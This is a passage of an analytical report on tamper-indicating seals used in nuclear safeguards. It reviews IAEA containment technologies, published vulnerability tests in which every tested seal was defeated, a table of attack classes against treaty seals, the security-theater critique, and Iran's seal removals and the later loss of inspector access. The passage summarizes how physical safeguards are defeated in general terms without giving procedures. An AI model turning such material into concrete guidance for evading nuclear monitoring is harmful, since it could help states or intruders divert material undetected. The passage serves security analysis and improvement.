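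External power makes battery changes less urgent, but the supply may belong to the host state. The IAEA noted in its 2022–2023 plans that few batteries could power its cameras reliably for long periods in extreme environments. Seals that hang in unheated stores must have a similar problem. Radiation also damages electronics, and the agency was expecting about 250 neutron shields for the memory cards in its cameras.

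The IAEA's reported availability of above 99.9% is therefore a respectable result, but it combines electronic seals with cameras, radiation monitors and measuring instruments. If equipment were used 10,000 times in a year and failed nine times, its overall availability would be 99.91%. But if 500 of those uses involved electronic seals and all nine failures were in seals, the availability of the seals alone would be only 98.2%. The IAEA credits redundancy and preventive maintenance for the high figure, so an inspectorate with the same seals but fewer spares and technicians should expect a lower one.

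### Guarding a room instead of each container

Inspectors often have to attach and check seals on top of tall casks or in places with high radiation, and at a store with 200 casks they may have to do this for each one. The IAEA's laser curtain avoids much of that work by scanning the boundary of a storage area and recording anything that crosses it. At the end of 2024 the agency had laser curtains at five facilities in four states, including a new one in Finland, and it had completed a field test in Germany.

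The curtain works best where people rarely need to go in. If a technician crosses the boundary to repair a light, the system records an intrusion, and the inspectors have to establish that the technician didn't touch any of the 200 casks. With individual seals, they could check that all the loops were intact. Another weakness is that an intruder who gets past the curtain unnoticed can reach every cask. A camera covering the same area would help with both problems.

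The IAEA's 2022–2023 plans included trials of millimeter-wave radar, which looked cheaper than a laser for small rooms and might also detect intrusions into equipment cabinets. The agency has also considered newer laser scanners, which might be able to track casks as well as detect someone entering. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), it still seeks outside support for new containment systems and for faster detection of breaches in unattended equipment, although neither is among its 17 top priorities.

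Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrapped the whole container in conductive fabric. Sensors across the fabric measure its electrical resistance, so a cut anywhere should show up, including at the back or underneath, where an inspector can't easily look. Smartt and colleagues report a test in which someone cut a 30 cm square of the fabric down the middle. The resistance rose by only about 2.5% while the two halves were still connected, then rose beyond the measurable range when they separated. Temperature changes also alter the resistance slightly, so the system has to correct for them to detect small cuts without false alarms.

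Laser mapping checks the container's own surface, so inspectors don't have to attach anything to it. On day 0 an inspector scans part of the surface, such as a welded joint, and stores a three-dimensional map of its pits, dents and other irregularities. On day 90 the inspector scans the same part again. If the maps match, this is the same container, and nobody has cut the joint open and rewelded it. IAEA inspectors used the system on spent-fuel casks in Canada in 2024, and after tests in Romania the agency made it available for verification there too.

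Laser mapping needs no battery or transmission between visits, and it leaves no device on the container for the host state to tamper with. The IAEA must still protect the stored map and the scanner. Like a passive seal, the method gives no warning before the next inspection and cannot show when the container was opened.

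## How quickly have seals been defeated in tests?

Nearly all the public figures on defeating seals come from one group, the Vulnerability Assessment Team that Johnston led at Los Alamos. He and a colleague, Jon Warner, later continued the work at Argonne National Laboratory. Between 1995 and 2006 the team reported on a growing collection of seals and defeated every one. A typical defeat took a minute or two and needed a few dollars' worth of tools. How worrying these results are depends on what the team counted as a defeat and which part of the work it timed.

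### How the team assessed a seal

Johnston describes an assessment as having twelve steps. The assessors first ask the staff who handle the seal how they really use it, because managers and manufacturers often have an incomplete or unrealistic picture. Next they play with the seal, brainstorm ways to attack it, and play with it again. Nobody may criticize an idea during the brainstorming, since a crazy idea sometimes leads to a practical one. The assessors rank the ideas only after these steps, then partly develop the most promising ones, work out which are feasible, and devise countermeasures.

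The last four steps are to perfect the attacks, demonstrate them, test them rigorously and test the countermeasures. Sponsors rarely want to pay for these steps, which are slow and expensive and tend to make security managers uncomfortable.

An assessment has no clear end point, because assessors can't tell when they have found the best attack. Johnston and Garcia also complain in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that they had too few seals to practice on. Sponsors often gave the team only one and wanted it back undamaged, although most manufacturers give out free samples and a real adversary could probably get plenty.

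The team judged each defeat against the inspection protocol for that seal. Johnston and Garcia list the other conditions in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*. One well-practiced person works alone, using fairly cheap tools and supplies available to the public. That person may also use an ordinary machine shop and any help the seal's manufacturer or user would readily give to anyone.

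Johnston (2006) notes in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* that attack time includes only the time the attacker spends at the container. If a technician in the ninety-day example practices for three weeks, then opens and reseals the container in 43 seconds on day 40, the attack time is 43 seconds.

### From 79 seals to 244

Johnston, Anthony Garcia and Kevin Grace published the first results in *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (1995). They examined 79 passive seals, some in use or under consideration for nuclear security, and learned to defeat all 79 with quick, low-tech methods.

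By 1996 the collection had grown to 94 seals, including 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cable seals and 3 electronic seals. The team demonstrated 132 defeats, one to three per seal. The attacks took an average of 4.3 minutes (from 3 seconds to 125 minutes) and cost an average of $56 (from 15 cents to $750). One person could easily carry the equipment for any of the attacks, and for some it fitted in a trouser pocket. Some attacks required a lot of practice or the manual skill of an average artist, but many did not.

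One slow attack pulls that average up. If a single defeat took 125 minutes, the other 131 took about 3.4 minutes on average.

Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, enlarged the study to 198 seals and 289 defeats. In a 2003 talk, *Towards Better Tamper and Intrusion Detection*, they reported that half of the defeats took 1.4 minutes or less. Devising an attack took between 5 seconds and 10 days, with a median of 36 minutes.

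By 2006, Johnston, Warner and colleagues had studied 244 seals in detail and demonstrated 393 attacks on them. Their paper *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* reports that the fastest attack on each seal took 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds. Devising that attack took 2.3 hours on average, with a median of 12 minutes. The tools and supplies cost $78 on average, with a median of $5. Once the team had the tools, attacking another seal of the same design cost 62 cents on average.

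| Year | Seals | Defeats demonstrated | Time at the container (mean / median) | Tools and supplies (mean / median) | Correlation between seal price and defeat time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 94 | 132 | 4.3 min / not given | $56 / not given | 0.08 |
| 2002–2003 | 198 | 289 | 3.9 min / 1.4 min | $126 / $8 | 0.12 |
| 2006 | 244 | 393 | 1.4 min / 43 s (fastest attack on each seal) | $78 / $5 (fastest attack on each seal) | 0.10 |

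The 2006 averages in the table cover only the fastest attack on each seal, while the earlier averages cover every defeat, including slow ones on seals that the team could also defeat quickly. The 2006 averages would therefore be lower even if nothing had changed, so the drop from 2003 to 2006 does not show that seals got worse or the team got better. The fastest time is arguably more useful, since an intruder can choose the method.

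Johnston and colleagues consider the 12-minute median the most important result because it means the attacks are fairly obvious. They often took much longer to become proficient at an attack than to think of it, but their averages leave out that practice and so cover only the shortest part of the job. Johnston and Garcia themselves list practice time among the things assessors should report. The 43 seconds matter much more to a thief who has to work in a parking lot than to a state that has the building to itself for ninety days.

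*Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006), an article in American Scientist, reports that 46 of the 244 designs (about 19%) were in use somewhere in the world for nuclear safeguards. Johnston wrote that the team had not yet seen a seal that required a sophisticated attack, even among those 46. The IAEA uses only a handful of seal types, so most of the 46 presumably belonged to national programs that guard their own material. The published averages combine the nuclear seals with tapes, plastic straps and all the other designs, so they don't show whether the nuclear seals took longer to defeat.

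### Does a more expensive seal take longer to defeat?

A seal's price was hardly related to how long it took to defeat. Across the 393 attacks, the correlation coefficient between price and defeat time was r = 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Squaring r shows that a straight line based on price accounts for 1% of the variation in defeat times. Each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds on average. At that rate, a $101 seal would take 30 seconds longer to defeat than a $1 seal.

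The team also rated the seals by level of technology, but this rating was only slightly more informative (r = 0.19). Johnston's explanation is that electronic seals have more parts to attack, and that inspectors trust the electronic reader too much, believing it when it indicates that a seal is good even if the seal shows obvious physical signs of tampering.

An inspectorate therefore can't use price as a guide to security. Money spent on security may still be worthwhile, because some of the price of an electronic seal pays for features that don't slow an intruder, such as a remote link and a long-lived battery. The correlation also covers only the time spent at the container, not the time spent working out the attack. If an expensive seal takes ten days to work out and a cheap one takes ten minutes, but a practiced intruder can then defeat either in a minute, the expensive one will look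 no better.

The evidence on electronic seals is limited, since only 3 of the 94 seals in one study and 6 of the 198 in the other were electronic. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, so a few very expensive seals could also strongly influence a straight-line fit.

### What would an inspector have noticed?

Inspectors were never asked to look for most of the attacks behind the 100% defeat rate. Measuring how often they miss a defeat would require giving them a mix of attacked and untouched seals without telling them which are which. Johnston and Garcia say sponsors were rarely willing to pay for a thorough test of this kind. Most were content to hear about the attacks, watch a demonstration or examine a few attacked seals. The totals therefore rest largely on the team's judgment of what an inspection would reveal.

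The team graded each defeat by how close an inspection they thought it would survive. A first-level defeat gets past the usual inspection. A second-level defeat survives an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal, and a third-level defeat also survives a careful look at the inside. A fourth-level defeat survives the best available forensic analysis. Johnston and Garcia put about 15% of the 289 defeats at the fourth level, because they couldn't identify any technique that would expose those defeats.

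That is about 43 defeats. Even if each was on a different design, the team had not demonstrated an attack that it expected to survive every possible examination on about 155 designs. This result is more relevant than the 100% for a seal like the IAEA's metal cup, which goes to a laboratory in Vienna. But the team had little reason to perfect an attack beyond what the usual inspection required, and the share at the fourth level would probably have been higher with more effort.

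At a 2006 seals conference in Santa Barbara, the team tested how well people could detect tampering. A college student, Sonia Trujillo, tampered with food and drug packages using low-tech methods, and 71 tamper-detection experts (72 in Johnston's article) tried to tell which packages she had opened. Johnston and Warner report in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* that the results were statistically the same as random guessing.

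The participants worked on tampering and knew that someone had tampered with some of the packages. A tired inspector looking at an unfamiliar product at the end of a shift has neither advantage. But consumer packaging is a poor stand-in for a treaty seal. Johnston describes it as cheap and unimaginative, and says manufacturers often design it to limit their legal liability. Unlike a treaty seal, a jar lid has no random scratch pattern on file in Vienna for comparison. The test shows that expertise and alertness are not enough when there is little to compare the object with.

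People can still misjudge seals when they have a genuine one for comparison. In another experiment, the team made counterfeits of ancient-style clay seal impressions and asked volunteers to pick them out. All the volunteers saw a genuine impression first, and some could keep it beside them. On average, they were wrong nearly a third of the time. They called far too many impressions fake, although they knew that only a small minority were. If one impression in ten was a counterfeit, a volunteer who accepted all of them would have been wrong only 10% of the time.

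The volunteers had no instructions on how to spot a counterfeit. The fakes were reliably smaller than the originals, by 7.5% or 9.5% depending on the material, so someone who knew to check the size could have caught them.

### How far to trust the totals

The team did not choose its 244 seal designs at random from the more than 5,000 types that Johnston estimated were on the market. The selection probably didn't bias the results toward weak seals, since over half of the designs were in use for critical applications. If users had known of much better seals, at least a few would probably have been in that half.

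The way the team counted seals is a bigger concern. In their 2003 talk, Johnston and colleagues mention four electronic seals that were not among the 198. They had tentatively identified attacks on these seals but not yet demonstrated them. If the team counted a seal only after defeating it, the success rate would be 100% no matter how many seals remained undefeated. Including the four would lower the overall rate only to 98%, but the rate for electronic seals would fall from six out of six to six out of ten. The team may well have defeated the four later.

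Outsiders can't check much of this, because the team would not identify the products or freely share its methods. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997) explains that the researchers did not want to single out commercial products and preferred to work with industry and government on improvements. Their caution is sensible, since a full account would teach smugglers how to defeat the seals. But it also prevents outsiders from looking up whether a particular IAEA seal was among the 244, or repeating the attack on it.

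The team also had an interest in the outcome, because by 2006 it had designed more than 20 seals and recommended them as a remedy for the faults of conventional ones. But its results had been much the same eleven years earlier, and other people have since defeated some ordinary seals without its help.

### Tests by other people

The best independent check comes from a lawsuit over voting machines in New Jersey. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist and expert witness in the case, had read the Los Alamos work but had never tried to defeat a seal. In October 2008 the state added several seals to its machines, including tape, a wire seal and a screw cap. Appel bought samples, at prices starting around 50 cents each, and worked on them in his basement. He writes in Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* that he could defeat all of them after about a day of thinking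 and experimenting.

The state told the court in January 2009 that it was replacing those seals. Appel wrote on the blog Freedom to Tinker that he worked out how to defeat the new ones in a day or two.

Appel's experience supports the Los Alamos claim that defeating ordinary seals takes no special expertise. It also gives a more realistic idea of the total effort, because his day included finding the attacks and trying them out. However, these were cheap commercial seals, and Appel, like the Los Alamos team, judged his own success. In the abstract of his later paper on the case, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (2011), he says seals are easy to defeat partly because of how people typically use them.

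Sandia tested seals for the US Department of Energy before Los Alamos published its first results. *Tamper-Indicating Devices and Safeguards Seals Evaluation Test Report Volume I* (Horton and Waddoups, 1993) ranked four loop seals for tamper resistance. A 59-cent cable lock came first. The E-cup, a crimped metal cup seal of the kind the IAEA uses, came second and cost about twice as much, which fits the Los Alamos finding on price. The ranking does not show how long either seal would take to defeat, and Horton and Waddoups withheld the vulnerability results behind it as too sensitive.

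Horton and Waddoups ranked adhesive seals in seven durability categories and in tamper resistance, then added up the eight rankings. Seals made of mylar, a tough polyester film, got the best total because they came first in every durability category, even though they came last in tamper resistance. A buyer who looked only at the total would have chosen the least tamper-resistant material.

Hackers also compete to defeat seals. In one contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention, ten teams attacked 17 kinds of seal and judges scored them out of 85. The winners scored 71.5, the last team scored 30.5, and the average was about 50. According to stits's *Defcon 21 Tamper Evident Contest Results*, the judges of the 2013 contest used the Los Alamos grades, which ran from 0 for an obvious break to 4 for a seal that looked as if the judges had applied it themselves.

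If the scoring was similar at the other contest, most teams left visible traces on many of the seals. The contestants had a deadline, and the judges expected tampering, which a routine inspector usually doesn't. Even so, the spread of scores suggests that skill and practice matter a good deal. The Los Alamos figures don't show this because they cover only people who had already practiced.

### What about the seals in use now?

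The Los Alamos figures are twenty years old, and Johnston and Warner's Argonne slides repeat the 2006 totals without adding any seals. The Field Verifiable Passive Seal and AUAS are too recent to have been in the study. Some older designs, such as the metal cup and Cobra, were in service at the time and may have been among the 46 nuclear seals.

*Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, explains that an unfavorable result in the IAEA's own vulnerability assessment can waste years of work, and describes assessing a seal while its designers can still change it. The IAEA obtained an improved adhesive label, VOID-3, this way. The results of such assessments stay confidential, and the IAEA does not appear to have published a defeat time or a miss rate for any of its current seals.

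The newest seals may be much better than the ones Los Alamos tested. The new passive seal, for instance, has etched patterns and a reader that give inspectors something to compare, which the experts in Santa Barbara lacked. The agency has not released enough information to tell whether a determined team could still defeat it in an afternoon.

Assessors could disclose more without helping intruders. Johnston and Garcia recommend that they provide an unclassified summary without the sensitive details, so that others can judge how thorough the work was. For the new passive seal, such a summary could state how many samples the assessors had, how many weeks they spent, and how many attacked seals inspectors caught in a blind test.

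## Do the test results apply to seals guarded by the inspected state?

The Los Alamos team tested seals against one person with cheap tools, and usually checked only whether a defeat would get past the normal inspection. Under a treaty, the intruder is a government, and the inspection may include a laboratory comparison with an image on file in Vienna. The published results therefore understate what the intruder can do, but may also understate the chance of detection, so the 100% defeat rate can't simply be applied to treaty seals.

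### Where a seal can be compromised

Johnston sorts most of the known attacks into ten classes, arranged here by the stage of the seal's life at which they mainly apply.

| Stage | Class of attack | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and storage | Backdoor | Putting a defect in the seal before anyone uses it |
| Manufacture and storage | Replicating | Getting a duplicate made at the factory |
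| Installation | Sabotaging the sealing process | Causing a wrong seal, a bad closure or an unclosed lid |
| Inspectors away | Picking | Opening the seal without damage |
| Inspectors away | Unsealing | Opening the seal, then repairing or hiding the damage |
| Inspectors away | Counterfeiting | Making a duplicate outside the factory |
| Inspectors away | Electronic | Interfering with sensors, power, signals or stored data |
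| Inspection | Reader | Tampering with the reader or imitating it |
| Record keeping | Seal data | Altering serial numbers or inspection reports |
| Any | Failure mode | Challenging the sealing program, or waiting for a mistake and exploiting it |

In the ninety-day example, the host state's first opportunity to tamper with the seals comes before day 0. The chapter *Security Printing and Seals* in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* explains that an opponent can defeat most security products by getting at them before their owner installs them. It opens with the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones's remark that a seal is only as good as the man carrying it in his briefcase. The IAEA can guard its stock in Vienna, but inspectors must carry the seals through the host state's airports and hotels.

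On day 0, someone other than the inspector may fit the seal. Johnston and Maerli (2003) point out in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* that a state worried about espionage may forbid foreigners to handle its containers. Its own staff would then attach the seals, perhaps while the inspectors watch. That gives the state a chance to handle each seal and close it badly.

Once the inspectors leave, the state can work on the closed seal or replace it. Johnston notes that a replacement often only needs to look right and seem to work, so it is much easier to make than a true duplicate. How closely it must match the original depends on the inspection.

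The reader is a particularly valuable target because inspectors may use one reader to check hundreds of seals. In 2003, Johnston and Maerli questioned the IAEA's practice of leaving verification equipment and calibration standards unattended, often under seal, in the facilities it inspects. If the state defeats the seal on a cabinet containing a reader, inspectors can no longer trust that reader's results for any other seal.

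Records are safer if the originals are in Vienna, but mistakes in them still help the state. Suppose an inspector writes down a wrong serial number on day 0. On day 90 the numbers don't match, and the inspectors decide it was a clerical error. After several such errors, they may dismiss a real substitution as another clerical error.

The state can also bribe an inspector. Johnston and Maerli regard a bribed inspector as working for the host state, and they knew of no seal designed to expose dishonesty by the person who installs or inspects it.

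### When the adversary owns the building

Domestic safeguards are the measures a country uses to protect its own nuclear material from thieves, terrorists and disloyal employees. Johnston and Maerli argue that people planning treaty inspections too often borrow equipment and habits from this work, although the two jobs have little in common.

In a domestic program, the people who rely on the seal own the building and employ the guards. An outsider should never get in, and an insider should have limited access under close supervision. In the ninety-day example, the building, the guards and the container all belong to the adversary. Johnston and Maerli object to a suggestion that the security fences at Russian nuclear sites could help with treaty monitoring, because the fences belong to the people being monitored.

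They estimate, very roughly, that a state can call on a million to a billion times more people and money than an individual or a small group. It matters more that a state can also call on the specialists they list, who are experts in secret entry, electronics, encryption and nuclear instruments. Staff who help with a violation will often be following government orders, so they can be loyal to their country and still deceive the inspectors. Unlike a thief inside a domestic facility, they may not have to hide from their colleagues, who may be helping them.

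The state may also know the equipment well. It has legitimate worries about safety and spying, so it can insist on understanding and approving whatever inspectors bring into its facilities. A domestic program can keep more of its methods secret.

Johnston and Maerli's examples of borrowed equipment include the metal cup seal. American laboratory staff said it had been modified for the IAEA, but the Los Alamos team examined it and found only very minor changes. Maerli and Johnston (2002), in *Safeguarding This and Verifying That*, similarly complain that backers of the T-1, a radio seal, were promoting it for treaty use without carefully analyzing its vulnerabilities. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, also found that few seals seemed to be designed for disarmament. This criticism applies less to the Field Verifiable Passive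 Seal, which the IAEA's own engineers designed for its inspectors.

Treaty inspectors are in one respect better placed than domestic guards to report a suspicious seal. A guard's report may embarrass a supervisor, who is responsible for the site's security and may not want to hear it. Inspectors are there to find problems, so their supervisors should, at least in theory, welcome such a report.

But accusing a government requires stronger evidence than searching an employee's car. A faint mark on a seal might be enough to justify the search, but the IAEA would probably want to remeasure the material before telling member states that anything was wrong.

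### Why does a defeat time of minutes matter less?

The fastest Los Alamos attacks took a median of 43 seconds, and a host state with ninety days has about 180,000 times as long. Even if a better seal made the attack a thousand times slower, the state could finish it in about twelve hours.

It is more useful to know whether any defeat would go undetected at the inspection on day 90. The seal would not be much safer if that defeat took a long time to devise, either. In its 2003 results, the Los Alamos team took at most ten days to devise each attack, but a state could assign ten specialists to study a seal design for years, because the IAEA keeps some designs in service for decades.

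Assessors can't rule out such a defeat. If they spend three weeks on a seal without defeating it, they have shown only that they couldn't defeat it in that time.

The time an attack takes at the container still matters if the state has to hide the work from a camera or repeat it many times. Suppose the state wants to open 200 containers at twelve hours each. One team working around the clock would need 100 days and miss the day-90 deadline, though two teams would finish in 50. A seal that takes a long time to defeat can therefore protect a large store better than a single container, but this helps little if one container holds enough material for a weapon.

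### The case for treaty seals

The best treaty seals should be much harder to defeat than the average seal in the Los Alamos collection, which included tapes and plastic straps. These treaty seals have unique identifiers, and if one goes to a laboratory, the intruder's work has to pass a much closer examination than most of the Los Alamos defeats were designed to pass.

A state may also find it hard to practice defeating the seals. Anyone can buy commercial seals, but the IAEA doesn't sell its own to the public. If the host state takes apart a seal installed at its own site, it has to explain why the seal is missing. This obstacle is probably temporary, since the state may have inspected the design during approval or may obtain samples through spying. Johnston advises assessors to assume that adversaries understand the security system they face.

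The IAEA's requirements also rule out many of the cheapest designs. But some of those requirements concern durability and ease of use, and a seal body that survives a fall is not necessarily harder to copy.

Cameras are a bigger obstacle, because the state has to open the container without leaving suspicious pictures. But the cameras are also in the state's facility, and in 2003 Johnston and Maerli called protecting cameras from tampering a largely unsolved problem.

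Trying to defeat a seal is also riskier politically for a state than openly breaking it. The state can blame a broken wire on a forklift, but if inspectors discovered a counterfeit seal or another attempted defeat, they would have strong evidence that someone meant to deceive them.

Maerli and Johnston argue that treaty safeguards don't need to be 100% reliable to deter cheating. Suppose a state gains G from an undetected diversion and loses C if inspectors discover it. If they notice a defeated seal with probability d, a state that cheats loses on average when d × C is greater than (1 − d) × G. C has to be more than four times G if d is 0.2, but only greater than G if d is 0.5.

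But nobody knows C in advance. Johnston and Maerli noted in 2003 that there were no predetermined penalties for breaking safeguards, and that a state might escape sanctions by stalling, bargaining or promising to behave better. They pointed to years of noncompliance in Iraq and North Korea. The people who defeat a seal for the state also face little personal risk, whereas someone who attacks a domestic facility may go to prison or be shot.

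Deterrence also depends on the state's own estimate of d. If its laboratory has sample seals, the state can practice on them until its specialists can no longer find traces of tampering. It still doesn't know everything the examiners in Vienna look for. This gives inspectors an advantage, which they partly give up when they check a seal in place.

### Is it security theater?

The security writer Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer but provide little or no security. Johnston and Warner, in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, apply the term to many sealing programs, including nuclear ones. After studying hundreds of seals and many programs, they concluded that the seals usually had serious design flaws, the protocols for using them were inadequate, and the people who installed and inspected them almost always lacked the training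 to detect tampering reliably.

They also list 25 warning signs, including great confidence in a product, a conflict of interest among its promoters, and a failure to let anyone with a hacker's mentality examine it. They judge that 16 of the 25 often apply to a typical nuclear sealing program and that another 6 are fairly common. For comparison, they count 6 typical signs and 5 occasional ones for the two-person rule, which requires at least two people to be present near certain nuclear material.

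Johnston and Warner's score is much weaker evidence than their experience of attacking seals. They wrote the list and did the scoring themselves, and they don't report what a program known to be effective would score. Some of the signs could also apply to good security, such as the task being exceedingly difficult. Guarding a container in someone else's building is exceedingly difficult however well the inspectors do it. Johnston and Warner accept that the scoring is debatable and that effective measures may show some of the signs.

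The IAEA only partly fits the list of warning signs. It has its seals assessed for vulnerabilities, it knows who the adversary is, and its new reader automatically records each check. But its assessments have sometimes come late in development, which is one of the warning signs. Its claim that nobody can replicate or replace the new seal's parts without detection resembles another.

Johnston and Warner do not include the confusion of domestic and treaty safeguards among the signs they consider common in nuclear sealing programs, although Johnston repeatedly criticized that confusion in 2002 and 2003.

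They concede that theater can reassure the public while better measures are in development, and that it can be a first step toward a new agreement because it is easier to negotiate than real security. They think its most important benefit may be to give inspectors a reason to enter a facility, where they can look around and talk to the staff. Even a mediocre seal does this, since someone has to come and check it.

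The criticism is convincing for a program in which inspectors glance at a printed number, but it is probably too harsh for one that compares random patterns and also uses cameras. Without published results from blind tests, outsiders have no good way to tell how much of the protection comes from the seal and how much comes from the state's uncertainty about it.

### Iran breaks seals in the open

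A state that is willing to break a seal in front of the inspectors doesn't need to defeat it. In late 2004, Iran agreed to freeze most of its nuclear program and voluntarily accepted seals on equipment at its uranium conversion plant in Isfahan. On 1 August 2005, it told the IAEA it intended to restart the plant.

The agency wanted about another week to install cameras. The IAEA (2005) told Iran that, to preserve continuity of knowledge, it was essential not to remove the seals or move the nuclear material until the cameras were in place and inspectors had verified the material. Arms Control Today reported that Iran started feeding uranium oxide into an unsealed part of the plant on 8 August, before the agency had fully tested its equipment.

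Two days later, Iranian officials removed the seals while inspectors watched, according to Mail & Guardian's *Iran breaks UN seals, resumes uranium conversion* (2005). The seals had been on the process lines and on a stock of uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate product. The IAEA (2005) confirmed that by then the cameras were fully working and inspectors had verified the uranium ore concentrate.

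The seals therefore did not prevent the restart, and inspectors would have learned about it without them. But the seals helped preserve inspectors' knowledge of the sealed equipment and material until cameras could take over. The early start in the unsealed part of the plant also shows how much the choice of what to seal matters.

Iran did much the same in January 2006. On 7 January, it asked the IAEA to remove specified seals at the Natanz enrichment site and two related locations before 9 January. Iran then began removing them itself, which inspectors confirmed. The seals covered centrifuge components, special steel and aluminum, manufacturing and quality-control equipment, two cylinders of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich), and some equipment in a pilot enrichment plant (IAEA, 2006). Other containment and surveillance measures still covered the pilot plant's centrifuge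 hall and the stations where gas entered and left.

In this case, inspectors learned from the seals which items they could no longer assume were untouched, and from what date to start checking. This is especially useful for centrifuge parts, which are much easier to move to another building than a conversion plant is.

The removals also had political consequences, although mainly because of the work Iran was resuming. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) records that the agency's board met from 2 to 4 February in response to Iran's decision. At the board's request, ElBaradei (2006), then the agency's head, reported the case to the UN Security Council. The seals made it difficult for Iran to restart the work quietly, but Iran had decided it could accept the consequences of doing so openly.

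### Seals that inspectors can't reach

Since June 2025, the problem in Iran has been inspectors' access. The IAEA said its inspectors had last verified the uranium enriched to 60% a few days before Israeli strikes began on 13 June. The agency then stopped its verification work and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. It agreed to new inspection procedures in September, but on 20 November it declared that agreement terminated.

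Inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities in 2025 but did not get into the bombed ones. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the nuclear material there. The agency aims to detect within one month a diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a possible weapon, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for seventeen months.

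The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and verification stopped once more. Inspectors have since returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that they had inspected nowhere else in the last quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites.

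Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. In its latest report, the IAEA urges Iran to take "incremental steps" toward access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

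In the meantime, the agency has to rely largely on satellite pictures, which can't show whether anyone has opened a container underground. Grossi said in the spring of 2026 that most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan, but that inspectors had been unable to check whether the material and the IAEA's seals remained there. Arab News' *Iran’s highly enriched uranium most likely still at Isfahan site* (2026) describes an image of a truck taking 18 blue containers into a tunnel there on 9 June 2025. In February 2026, the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

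Seals can't help with a place inspectors have never visited. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

The agency told Iran in January 2026 that, without reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. It can say this without proving a diversion or finding a broken seal. A state that blocks inspections can therefore keep a container's contents secret, but the agency then can't confirm that they are still there.

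If inspectors return, any seal that survived intact with the right identifier would be evidence that its container had stayed closed since the last check, although after so long they would have good reason to remeasure the uranium anyway. Before the strikes, they had verified 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg, so even if every seal were intact, the remaining 8 kg would still be unverified.

A broken seal would be harder to interpret, because an explosion, a tunnel collapse or a person could have broken it. If the seal was electronic, its log might show whether the loop opened during the strikes or, say, eight months later on a night without any. That record may not stay available, because if any of the seals are EOSS seals without external power, even main batteries fitted in June 2025 would be due to run out around June 2027.

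## How can seals and their inspection be improved?

Johnston's team judged that 60% of the 393 attacks it demonstrated had simple, inexpensive countermeasures. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) explains that some of these were small changes to the seal, but more often they changed how people install and inspect it. Another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were not especially simple or cheap. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, a web page from the team's later home, repeats both figures. The remaining 13%, about 51 attacks, presumably had no practical remedy.

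These are percentages of attacks, and an intruder needs only one that works. The team found one to eight attacks on each seal. Suppose a seal is open to three attacks, each with a 60% chance of having a cheap remedy. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three have one is only 22%, or 66% if the inspectors also adopt the harder remedies. The percentages are mostly forecasts, since sponsors seldom paid the team to test its countermeasures.

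### Training inspectors on defeated seals

An inspector who has only handled intact seals doesn't know what traces a particular attack leaves. Johnston and colleagues want inspectors to learn the weaknesses of the seal they use, handle many defeated samples, and practice spotting them. They found that many seal users were unwilling or unable to pay for this training.

Ordinary inspectors do miss defeated seals. The Los Alamos National Laboratory team tried 7% of the attacks, or about 28, in rigorous blind or double-blind tests on people who used or inspected the seals, and those people missed them. In less formal tests, users missed a similar number. The team does not report how the same people did after training, so these tests don't show how much training would have helped. Training could not have helped much with defeats that leave no trace an inspector can see.

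Practice need not take much staff time. Two days a year for 250 inspectors (an illustrative number) would take 500 working days, or a little over two full-time staff. That is about as many as the IAEA needs to examine its returned metal seals. The defeated samples would need guarding, because a host state that saw them could work out which attacks the inspectors can recognize and use others instead.

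### Comparing a seal with its picture

Comparing a seal with a picture from day 0 helps expose a counterfeit, because the inspector doesn't have to rely on memory. A side-by-side comparison alone is not enough, as the volunteers' mistakes with the clay seal impressions showed.

A blink comparator makes small differences between two pictures easier to see by switching rapidly between them, so that anything that has moved or changed size appears to jump. Johnston and Warner list a seal that uses one, a box of beads that would presumably shift if anyone disturbed the box. The two pictures must be taken from the same position and angle, in the same lighting, or everything will appear to jump. Keeping these conditions constant is one advantage of the fixed camera holder for the Cobra seal, and of a reader with its own lens and light.

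The comparison is only as trustworthy as the reader and the stored picture. The Los Alamos team found that readers for seals with random patterns tended to be fairly easy to fool, even without a copy of the seal. An inspector could catch some of this tampering by also testing the reader on a seal it should reject.

### Random checks and used parts

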